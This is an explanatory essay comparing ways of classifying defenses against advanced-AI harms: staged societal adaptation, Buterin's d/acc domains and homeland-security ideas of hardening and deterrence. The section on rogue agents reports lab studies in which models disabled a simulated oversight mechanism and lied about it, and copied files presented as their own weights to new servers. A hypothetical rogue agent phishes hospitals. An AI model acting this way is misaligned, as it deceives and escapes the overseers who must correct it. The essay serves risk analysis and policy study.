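# How defenses against harms from advanced AI are classified: societal adaptation, defensive acceleration and homeland-security postures

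## What it means to sort defenses against AI harms

A classification of defenses against AI harms sorts the measures a society can take to protect itself from advanced AI, meaning systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of people. These measures include laws against certain uses, spam filters, spare capacity in the power grid, police cooperation across borders, and software that detects forged video. Governments, companies and researchers all work on such defenses, but they often have different measures in mind.

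Older technologies raise the same sorting problem. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an introductory essay, attributes this to seat belts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits, awareness campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving. One could sort these measures by when they work (a speed limit before the crash, an airbag during it), by what they alter (the car, the driver, the law) or by who has to act (the manufacturer, the police). An airbag can therefore be classified under "during the crash", "car" and "manufacturer" without contradiction.

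Three schemes classify defenses against AI harms by different properties. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by the stage of harm they interrupt. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a program that the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed, sorts them by domain (physical, biological, cyber or information). US homeland-security doctrine sorts them by mission, such as preventing an attack or recovering from one. A single measure can therefore have a place in all three schemes. The schemes would conflict only if they included incompatible claims about the same thing, such as whether a measure works.

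### Why the headings matter

Sorting defenses affects how they are funded. Climate policy separates mitigation (cutting emissions) from adaptation (coping with the warming that still occurs, for example with flood defenses). Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Anyone calculating that figure, or arguing that it should be higher, must first decide which projects count as mitigation and which as adaptation.

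Bernardi and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, between capability-modifying interventions, which change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them, and adaptation, which reduces harm while the capabilities and their spread stay fixed. They think work on the most advanced systems leans heavily toward capability-modifying interventions, but they don't quantify the imbalance, so a funder can only take this as an informed impression.

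A heading can also make clear who is responsible for a defense. The tables in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) pair indicators for judging AI companies with actions from a risk-management profile by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. For example, they pair the indicator for incident disclosure with reporting incidents to oversight bodies and adding them to public databases. An outsider can check whether a particular company has taken these actions, which isn't possible with a general call for more resilience.

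Sorting defenses can also reveal gaps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) criticizes discussion of AI safety for concentrating "almost entirely on prevention and alignment" (alignment means getting a system's goals to match what people intend). That criticism only makes sense if the list of defenses includes something after prevention. But if a scheme has no heading for some kind of defense, people who work through the headings one by one will not notice that it is missing, and may never fund it. An empty heading does not always mean neglect, because there may be nothing useful to put there.

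"Resilience" is the hardest term to match across classification schemes. Bernardi and colleagues use it for a society's capacity to adapt, and they grant that it has other standard meanings. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe building societal resilience as preparing to absorb shocks and recover from them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes resilience to the defenses themselves. If a government had to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system, the shutdown would also do damage, and a society can prepare for that.

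### AI agents and the harm they can do

Much of the recent concern is about AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, adaptively perform tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. An agent can interact with its environment by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents.

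Most current agents combine a language model with ordinary software. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation. It then carries out whatever action the model's output specifies, such as opening a page, running a command or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent repeats this loop until the task ends. If a step fails, the model receives that result too, and the agent can try another way.

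Harm can come from misuse, an accident or a rogue agent. In misuse, somebody intends the harm. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a cybercriminal who uses a general-purpose model to mass-produce deceptive emails and get into a company's systems. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, but people used the system in a way that carried a worrying chance of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents make accidents harder to catch, because they act on their own and a person may not be able to step in before the damage happens.

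A rogue AI agent is a system that acts over many steps against the wishes of those responsible for it, or beyond their control. Bernardi and colleagues call the harmful step in their causal chain "use", but they concede in a footnote that the word fits rogue agents badly, since such an agent may have no user.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system could end up acting against everyone's wishes. The first is that its goal poorly represents what people wanted. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The second is that it learns the wrong lesson from training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These results matter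 because both systems were competent at something other than what their makers intended.

The line between misuse and a rogue agent is not sharp, because a person can set an agent loose on purpose. Not every rogue agent is a catastrophe, either. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, for example through internet access or permission to make payments. An agent that has escaped its owner's control for a weekend is still rogue, but it falls far short of this definition if a hosting company could switch it off with one command.

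### Hazards and adversaries

Risk analysts distinguish hazards, such as floods, from adversaries, such as burglars, and the calculations for defending against them differ. Leaving a stretch of riverbank unprotected does not make a storm more likely to strike a town, but a burglar will try a house's windows to find a way in.

In a hypothetical example, a company owns two identical warehouses, and one storm a year hits one or the other with equal probability. A storm that hits an unprotected warehouse has an 80% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $80,000 a year. Reinforcing the first warehouse cuts that chance to 20%. The expected annual loss is then $10,000 from the first warehouse and $40,000 from the second, or $50,000 in all.

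A burglar who strikes once a year, with the same chances of success and the same loss as the storm, can look at both buildings first and choose the unreinforced one. Reinforcing only the first building therefore leaves the expected loss at $80,000. The loss falls to $20,000 only if the company reinforces the second building too.

Treating the chance of an attack as fixed is a mistake when the attacker can respond to defenses, as a burglar can. Analysts break risk down into threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how bad it would be). For terrorism the three depend on one another, as the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains, and the probability of each threat changes as defenders harden their targets. Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can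 Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) argues that the methods engineers use for machines and natural disasters are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists research their options before choosing. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) draws the same distinction for bioterrorism. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change which risks rank highest and may understate the danger.

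Attackers can respond to hardening in ways other than moving to a softer target. In a game-theory model by Zhuang and Bier (2007), where the attacker moves after the defender, more spending on defense can lead the attacker to put in less effort, because the expected gain is smaller, or more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success. Hardening can therefore work against adversaries, but its value depends on how they respond, which is not a concern when defending against a storm.

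Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control, such as an AI agent going rogue, as a malfunction, alongside fabricated information and flawed code. That is fair by origin, since nobody intended it. The official vocabulary of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is consistent with this. The *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) has separate entries for "accidental hazard" and "adversary". The 2008 edition, as reprinted in *Appendix E Glossary*, defines an accidental hazard as a source of harm that arises from negligence, error or unintended failure. It defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government", a list that does not mention AI agents.

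But an agent that tries another route when one is blocked behaves much more like the burglar than the storm. The warehouse arithmetic applies to any agent that reacts to the defense, even one with no malice and no deep understanding of what it is doing. A planner who groups rogue agents with equipment failures because both begin as errors will probably overestimate what a partial defense achieves.

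### Hardening, interdiction and deterrence

A defender has two broad ways to stop an attack. Hardening makes the target more difficult to harm, while interdiction means finding the attacker and stopping, seizing or disabling it or its means of attack. For the warehouses, thicker doors are hardening, and arresting the burglar or impounding his van is interdiction. The doors protect only one building, but against every burglar, while the arrest protects both warehouses and all the neighbors' buildings from a single burglar.

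Hardening and interdiction need different knowledge. An owner who wants to harden a building has to know the building, but interdiction requires somebody to find the burglar. This raises the problem of attribution, or establishing who or what is behind an attack. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a study of how states might discourage cyberattacks, describes how hard attribution is online. Skilled attackers hide their tracks, and even when investigators identify a hacker, they often cannot tell with confidence what the motive was or whether a foreign government gave the orders. Interdiction can sometimes work without full attribution. A company that wants to switch off a server needs to know which one, but it can learn later who rented it and why.

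Defenders can also try to discourage an attack before it starts, which is called deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a would-be attacker that the attack will probably fail and waste resources, while deterrence by punishment persuades them that the penalty will outweigh the gain even if the attack succeeds.

Denial overlaps with hardening but is not the same. A thick door hardens the warehouse even if the burglar never notices it, but it deters him only if he sees it and believes it will keep him out. Punishment overlaps with interdiction in a similar way. An arrest stops one burglar, and news of it may deter others.

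Siebens and Pytlak stress that both kinds of deterrence assume an actor who weighs costs against benefits. Deterrence by punishment also requires that the defender be able to work out whom to punish. In *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?*, Egel, Tarini and colleagues (2023) examined cases including the SolarWinds hack and the unexplained illnesses that the press called Havana Syndrome. They concluded that denial through defense is likely to be the only approach that blunts threats whose source and method are ambiguous.

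Punishment is harder to apply to rogue agents than to anonymous hackers. A threat of prison or sanctions can reach an agent's owner or a person who set it loose, but it is unclear what threat would reach the agent itself. An agent that estimates its chances of success and drops unpromising targets might respond to something like denial, but it may then move on to the next target, as the burglar did.

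### A rogue agent and the hospitals

A hypothetical case brings these ideas together. An AI agent outside its owner's control is running on rented servers and sending phishing emails to hospitals to steal credentials (user names and passwords) and money. The emails appear to come from a supplier, a colleague or the IT desk, and they ask the reader to log in on a fake page or pay a false invoice.

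Anyone dealing with this case would face several unknowns. The owner may not know that the agent is still running. The servers may be in the owner's name, in a stolen name or in the name of a company that never checked. A stolen password might open patient records, or it might be used to send the next round of messages from a real hospital address. The agent may be collecting money only to pay for its servers, with no person profiting.

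Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new machines, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. But an agent that starts on servers its owner has already rented does not face those checks. In one laboratory study, researchers also presented a model with files described as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. Bengio and colleagues' evidence stops in December 2025, and they report that the length of task agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so the limits they found may not last.

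## Societal adaptation: sorting defenses by the stage of harm they interrupt

An AI agent that sends phishing emails to hospitals causes harm through a sequence of events. Developers train a model, someone obtains it and runs it as an agent, the agent sends emails, a nurse types her password into a fake page, and weeks later a hospital loses money or patient records. People can intervene before each of these events. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., May 2024) sorts interventions by the event they come before.

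### The five steps

The paper calls the steps development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is the cybercriminal with the AI-written emails, here spear-phishing emails, which target a particular person. Sending the emails is the use. In a case of misuse, the initial harm is the first success in the attacker's plan, here getting into a company's sensitive files. The impact is whatever follows. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people might die as a result.

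The table shows the intervention that comes before each step, with examples from the paper fitted to the phishing case.

| Step | Intervention before it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Development intervention | Train the model to refuse harmful requests; make its output easy to identify as AI-generated |
| Diffusion | Diffusion intervention | Release the model in stages; cut off customers who break the terms of service |
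| Use | Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; threaten offenders with punishment |
| Initial harm | Defense | Train staff to spot phishing; limit sensitive files to a few people, who also need a colleague's approval |
| Impact | Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones; give staff with relevant know-how less reason to work for the foreign buyer |

Development and diffusion interventions are both capability-modifying. The other three are forms of adaptation.

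### What each definition holds fixed

Bernardi and colleagues define each kind of adaptation conditionally. Avoidance reduces the expected extent of harmful use, given that the capability has spread. Defense reduces the expected extent of the initial harm, given that the harmful use occurs. Remedy reduces the expected negative impact that follows from the initial harm, given that this harm occurs. "Expected" here means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

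These conditions prevent counting the same measure twice. If a new law halves the number of phishing emails, break-ins will also fall by half. The law is still not a defense measure, because the remaining emails will succeed at the same rate.

A measure's category depends on the stage at which it takes effect, which can differ from when people put it in place. A company must plant decoy documents before a break-in, but they count as a remedy because they do nothing until the thief has the files. Courts impose prison sentences after the harm, but Bernardi and colleagues classify penalties as avoidance because the threat of them discourages the harmful use. They divide avoidance into making the harmful use more difficult, which they match to deterrence by denial, and making its consequences worse for the user, which they match to deterrence by punishment.

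### The arithmetic of expected loss

Bernardi and colleagues don't write their scheme as a formula, but it fits one that risk analysts use:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this formula to each route an attacker might take and add up the results. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defense mainly reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy reduces the loss from each success.

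Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals send 1,000 phishing emails a week to a group of hospitals, 1% of the emails succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1% × $50,000, or $500,000 a week. Halving any one factor cuts the loss to $250,000. Halving all three cuts it to 500 × 0.5% × $25,000, or $62,500, an eighth of the original. The best argument for working at several stages at once is that moderate improvements at each stage multiply together.

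Attackers' improvements multiply in the same way. If AI lets the criminals send ten times as many emails and doubles their success rate, the weekly loss rises to 10,000 × 2% × $50,000, or $10 million. Halving all three factors would then leave a loss of $1.25 million, two and a half times the loss before AI. To get back to $500,000, the hospitals would need a twentyfold reduction, which they could achieve by halving the attempts, cutting the success rate to a fifth and halving the loss per success.

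Real inputs are much harder to find. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks and splits attempts into the number of attackers and how often they attack. In the companion method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts estimate the loss from attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how much AI raises each factor. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI's complaint center recorded for 2024 as a lower bound, and describe their own attack volumes and success rates as illustrative. For now, the formula is more useful for comparing defensive measures than for forecasting losses.

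It can also mislead, because attackers may respond to a defense by increasing their effort, as they can in Zhuang and Bier's model. Suppose a better spam filter halves the success rate to 0.5%. An agent that sends emails at almost no cost can double its output, and 2,000 × 0.5% × $50,000 is $500,000 again. The definition of defense misses this response because it holds use fixed. Attackers' responses can also help the defender. Good backups let a hospital refuse to pay a ransom, which reduces the loss and may make the next attack less worthwhile.

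### Why controlling the models is not enough

The case for adaptation starts with the falling cost of training AI models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3, a language model, in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate they cite, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If regulators supervise every developer whose models exceed a fixed level of capability, falling costs will bring in smaller and smaller organizations, and perhaps one day individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think supervising them all would be both impractical and undesirable. Supervising only the most capable systems at any given time would be easier, but dangerous older capabilities would then spread without supervision.

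These prices are from 2020 and 2022, which is old for such a fast-moving field, and one of them is a company's claim about its own product. They support the direction of the trend but don't show what a given capability costs in 2026. The huge sums companies now spend don't refute the argument, which is about the cost of reaching a level that others have already reached. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, but that money pays for advancing the frontier.

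Bengio and colleagues find that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power when it answers. A count of large training runs therefore captures less of what matters than it did in 2024. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* adds that turning a model into an agent requires software, a platform and some customization, but not a huge training run. Governments can use access to computing power as leverage over the few companies that train the largest models, but it gives them much less leverage over the many companies that build agents.

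Bernardi and colleagues also argue that safeguards fail. Some developers release models without them, as Mistral did with some of its models so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Small teams with access to a model's weights can remove safeguards cheaply, and users without that access can sometimes get around them with carefully written prompts. Developers can also lose control of their models, as Meta did when Llama leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

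In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues judged that the failure of safeguards had done relatively limited harm so far. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Leading developers don't agree on when to add protection. Anterola and colleagues compared three developers' safety policies and found two cyber thresholds at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind and none in the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026.

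The remaining argument is that restrictions on models also block good uses. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology to hinder bioterrorists, but this would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. Publishing a model's weights has enabled people to produce sexual images of others without their consent, but it also lets outsiders examine and improve the model. If society can deal with the harmful uses directly, it can keep more of the benefits.

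This argument applies to some adaptation measures too. A law against deceptive election videos can restrict satire, and requiring people to prove they are human before opening a social media account burdens honest users who want to stay anonymous. Bernardi and colleagues grant that adaptation isn't failsafe. They want it used alongside controls on the models, and their main worry is that readers will take the paper as a reason to neglect those controls.

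### Three worked cases

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three threats. They make no claim about how likely the threats are or how well the suggested measures would work, so the cases illustrate how to search for defenses rather than which ones to adopt.

The first is election manipulation. The use is making synthetic media, such as a video that impersonates a candidate, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters form false beliefs relevant to the election, including about when and where to vote. The impact is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want, along with distrust and instability. For avoidance, governments can criminalize election interference, within the limits of free speech, and platforms can ask for proof of humanity from people opening accounts. Defense includes public awareness campaigns, records of where media came from, and detection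 tools that help platforms label or remove fakes. As a remedy, officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote, as authorities in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons.

Bernardi and colleagues also mention the "liar's dividend," which lets a politician dismiss a real recording once people believe that any recording might be fake. This creates a problem that the case doesn't resolve. An awareness campaign that teaches voters to doubt what they see may protect them from fakes but also make the politician's excuse more believable. The same measure can thus reduce the initial harm and worsen the impact.

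The second case is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The initial harm is that a power grid or hospital network is damaged or goes offline, and the impact includes deaths and economic damage. Attackers have already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities without AI, but they had the resources of a state. Small groups may be more willing to attack because they fear retaliation less. Avoidance here means international agreements that help governments detect, track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders so that defenders can neutralize them early. This comes close to interdiction. For defense, the paper suggests AI that finds and patches software flaws, and networks for sharing information about attacks. Remedies include compensation, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid.

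An analyst who adds up losses across society would give compensation less credit than one who looks at how badly each victim suffers. If an insurer pays a hospital $50,000, the hospital is better off, but the insurer has $50,000 less, so the total loss to society may be much the same. Bernardi and colleagues focus on how people fare, and note that workers who lose their jobs to AI could even end up better off financially if the payments were large enough.

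In the last case, people gradually lose control to AI decision-makers. Nobody needs to intend harm. Companies, governments and armies hand over decisions because AI seems cheaper or better, and as the work becomes harder for people to check, they rely on AI to audit it too. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The impact ranges from biased or reckless decisions to an existential catastrophe if the systems' goals conflict with human ones.

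For avoidance, regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until AI systems prove trustworthy, much as they require trials for new drugs. Defenses include audits of AI decisions before anyone acts on them, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep a person in the decision, such as a US bill proposed in 2023 that would have kept AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene in companies, and organizations could pool reports of incidents. Removal is plausible when an AI has replaced a company's board, but less so once the agencies themselves depend on AI. It works best well before the worst outcome in the chain of harm.

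### Where the categories blur

One objection is that the categories overlap. In the cyberterrorism case, the paper classifies better detection of intruders as avoidance, but information sharing that helps detect stealthy attacks as defense. Bernardi and colleagues concede that one intervention can act at several points, and that an analyst could map a real sequence of events onto their five steps in various equally valid ways. They also say that in accidents, what counts as the "initial harm" depends more on the analyst's choice. They advise fixing the use, harm or impact of interest first, then working out the other steps from it.

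The invented phishing example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 4% of the 1,000 emails capture a password and 25% of captured passwords open an account, which gives the same ten successes a week as before. If the hospitals then require a second login step, such as a code on a phone, and only 2.5% of captured passwords work, the weekly loss falls from $500,000 to $50,000.

The second login step is a defense if the initial harm is the opened account, because it cuts the chance of success from 1% to 0.1%. It is a remedy if the initial harm is the stolen password, because it cuts the average loss per stolen password from $12,500 to $1,250. It saves $450,000 a week either way, so the blurring isn't a problem for someone choosing between measures, provided they calculate the effect on the whole chain. It is a problem for someone reporting what share of a budget goes to remedies, because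 that share can change even if the projects stay the same.

The line between adaptation and capability modification is more important, because Bernardi and colleagues' main complaint is that work on advanced AI leans too heavily toward capability modification. They don't always keep to that line. They list investment in making AI systems act according to human wishes among the defenses against loss of control, although they class training a model to refuse harmful requests as a development intervention. They also recommend staged release, a diffusion intervention, because it gives society time to adapt. Anyone measuring the imbalance would first have to decide how to classify such cases.

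### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

Measures can become outdated as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. Society identifies and assesses risks and possible responses, carries out the chosen responses, and measures how well they work, using the results in the next round. They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle, so a country could have excellent spam filters and still not be resilient if it had no way of noticing that the filters had stopped working.

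The first step depends on information from several points in the chain. Reports of large training runs can indicate where new capabilities will appear. Tests before release can show what a model can do, usage data can show where people rely on it, and incident reports can show what went wrong. Getting this information early gives defenders more time to prepare. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to secure infrastructure against cyberattacks in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws.

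A society can understand a risk and still be slow to act on it. Effective measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why a society may fail to act: the people who have to cooperate may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack the money or skills, and countries may fail to coordinate. Delay could be especially harmful where damage is hard to undo. For example, if AI caused mass unemployment and then political instability, restoring order would be harder than helping workers at the start would have been.

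### Trying to measure resilience

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to measure a country's resilience with indicators, which are observable stand-ins for things that can't be observed directly. They divide the indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for immediate response and recovery after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiled medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, such as security standards.

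The groups overlap, and hospital capacity could plausibly belong to either vulnerability or coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. This would have been more precise, and similar to Bernardi and colleagues' "holding fixed" definitions. Gandhi and colleagues decided it would be too hard to put into practice, because it requires knowing what would have happened without a response. Conditional definitions in general have this problem. They separate the effects of different measures on paper, but they depend on outcomes that nobody can observe.

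Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, looking at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological attacks. In their data, 30.5% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of 19.53% across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. Australia ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, but it didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA before sale. They could suggest where Australia might improve, but they could not say whether its resilience was adequate, because they had no ideal level to compare it with and had not assessed other countries in the same way.

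They left out loss of control because they thought the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity for it were still underdeveloped, so the framework omits the risk for which past experience offers the least guidance. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* later adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience also served the company's product strategy, such as verifying agents' identities and selling security tools. It was weaker on firm limits set in advance, emergency shutdown obligations and compensation for people harmed. These results reflect what Microsoft disclosed, which may differ from what it does in private. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if companies mostly provide the kinds of resilience they can sell.

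The same work warns that "resilience" can become a buzzword that makes AI's spread seem inevitable and shifts the burden of adjusting onto the people who have to live with the technology. Bernardi and colleagues' definitions could be used this way. They hold diffusion fixed to isolate the effect of adaptation, but a company could present that as a reason not to question the diffusion.

### Resilience in later policy debate

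Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report has a section on societal resilience, which sorts measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt to become less vulnerable to the next one. Against AI-enabled cyberattacks, stronger logins help a hospital resist. Isolating infected machines while backup systems run critical operations helps it absorb the attack, and restoring data from offline copies helps it recover. Mandatory reporting or better incentives for security can help the whole sector adapt. Avoidance and most of defense fall under "resist", and remedy falls mainly under "absorb" and "recover". Bengio and colleagues use "adapt" for only one of their four functions, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for everything that comes after diffusion.

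Bengio and colleagues say their categories overlap as well. Their more serious caveat is that there is little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI risks. Many examples come from floods, epidemics and conventional cybercrime. Recovery also depends on systems outside the one under attack. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital could restore its records after an attack and still be unable to treat patients if its suppliers were offline.

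They also describe a funding gap, which arises because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, and the UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants, whereas private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion across several causes, including technical work on AI resilience, but without a breakdown, the share for resilience is unclear.

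Some people favor resilience because they doubt that AI will be as extraordinary as its developers claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like others before it and recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic interventions premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and summarizes the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

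Bernardi and colleagues would agree with the first half of that advice. They hold diffusion fixed for the sake of analysis and see benefits in it, but they also want interventions that modify AI capabilities to remain crucial to managing risk. Narayanan is also more optimistic about preparedness. His slides describe preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track, while Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested.

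*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise but suggests that the policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that, because AI is not normal, slowing down defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones would be especially dangerous. People with opposite expectations about AI can therefore support the same defenses, such as spam filters and backup generators, but they should disagree about how soon those defenses are needed. If AI's effects take decades to arrive, a society can go through the adaptation cycle several times and learn from its failures, as it did with cars. If they arrive within a few years, it may have to build many of its defenses before the first serious attack shows which ones it needs.

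## Defensive acceleration (d/acc): sorting defenses by domain

In his d/acc program, Vitalik Buterin calls for building such defenses early. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single company controls it. He wants other technologies to spread control in the same way.

Buterin set out the program in November 2023 in an essay, *My techno-optimism*. A month earlier the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto celebrating technology and markets, and Buterin agreed with much of it. He noted that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars did little to interrupt the trend. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead it in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to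 protect it. Solar panels improved so much because decades of worry about the climate moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

### What the "d" stands for

Buterin has two main fears about AI. One is that it could wipe people out. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8% or 9%, down from about 10% the year before. The other is that it could let a handful of people watch and control everyone else, creating a permanent dictatorship. He dislikes plans that put advanced AI in the hands of one trusted body, because they reduce the risk of extinction but make dictatorship easier.

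In nine online polls, Vitalik Buterin asked whether people would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI for a decade or make everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay every time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central control is unsurprising. The polls are weak evidence about the public, but they show why Buterin wanted a program that didn't depend on a central authority.

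The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. In practice, a technology has to make defense easier relative to attack without concentrating power. Spam filtering meets only the first condition. It protects inboxes, but the need for it has made running an independent email service very hard, so a few large companies now handle most email.

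Buterin has kept to these tests. The description of the interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) uses "sanctuary technology" for systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

### Four domains

Buterin divides defensive technology into four domains. He first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. He then splits atoms by scale, into large things such as missiles and power lines and small things such as viruses, and splits bits by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is.

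| Domain | How he derives it | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Atoms, large scale | Satellite internet; home solar power; local food production |
| Biological | Atoms, small scale | Air filters; virus monitoring in wastewater; vaccines in nasal sprays |
| Cyber | Bits, attacker easy to agree on | More secure operating systems; login with a hardware device; zero-knowledge proofs |
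| Information | Bits, attacker harder to agree on | Community Notes; prediction markets; scam warnings in cryptocurrency wallets |

The physical domain includes missile defense, but Buterin thinks sturdy infrastructure is more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a village with its own solar power and food would be much safer, and its solar panels would be hard to use against anyone else.

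For the biological domain, he imagines a virus that each infected person passes to 18 others. He guesses that filtering indoor air could cut this number to nine or fewer without anybody changing their behavior. An epidemic shrinks only when the number falls below one, so if filters cut it to nine, other measures would have to prevent more than eight in every nine of the remaining infections. His plan therefore also includes early detection and fast vaccines.

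Zero-knowledge proofs, Buterin's favorite example in the cyber domain, let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. Many websites make visitors solve puzzles to show that they aren't part of an automated attack, and people who use privacy tools or live in poorer countries get more of these puzzles. With a zero-knowledge proof, a visitor could show that she is a real, unique person without revealing who she is. The website would see the same code if she came back, so an attacker couldn't pose as a million visitors.

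Community Notes, in the information domain, is a system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts and rate each other's corrections. Its algorithm looks for notes that people with opposing politics both find helpful. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

rating = note's helpfulness + user's friendliness + (note's polarity × user's polarity)

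Polarity measures political leaning, and friendliness measures how generously a user rates notes in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that right-leaning users have a polarity of +1, left-leaning users have −1, and everyone's friendliness is zero. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a polarity of 0.8 gets a rating of 1.0 from the right and −0.6 from the left. A factual note with a helpfulness of 0.7 and a polarity of zero gets 0.7 from everyone. If nine in ten raters lean right, the partisan note has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.7. Community Notes still favors the factual note because it selects notes by helpfulness, so no official has to decide what is true.

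Buterin's test for the cyber domain is whether people can agree that the attacker, such as someone breaking into a wallet, is in the wrong. This is easy to confuse with attribution, but people can usually agree without knowing who the attacker is. A threat can therefore belong in the cyber domain and still be extremely hard to trace.

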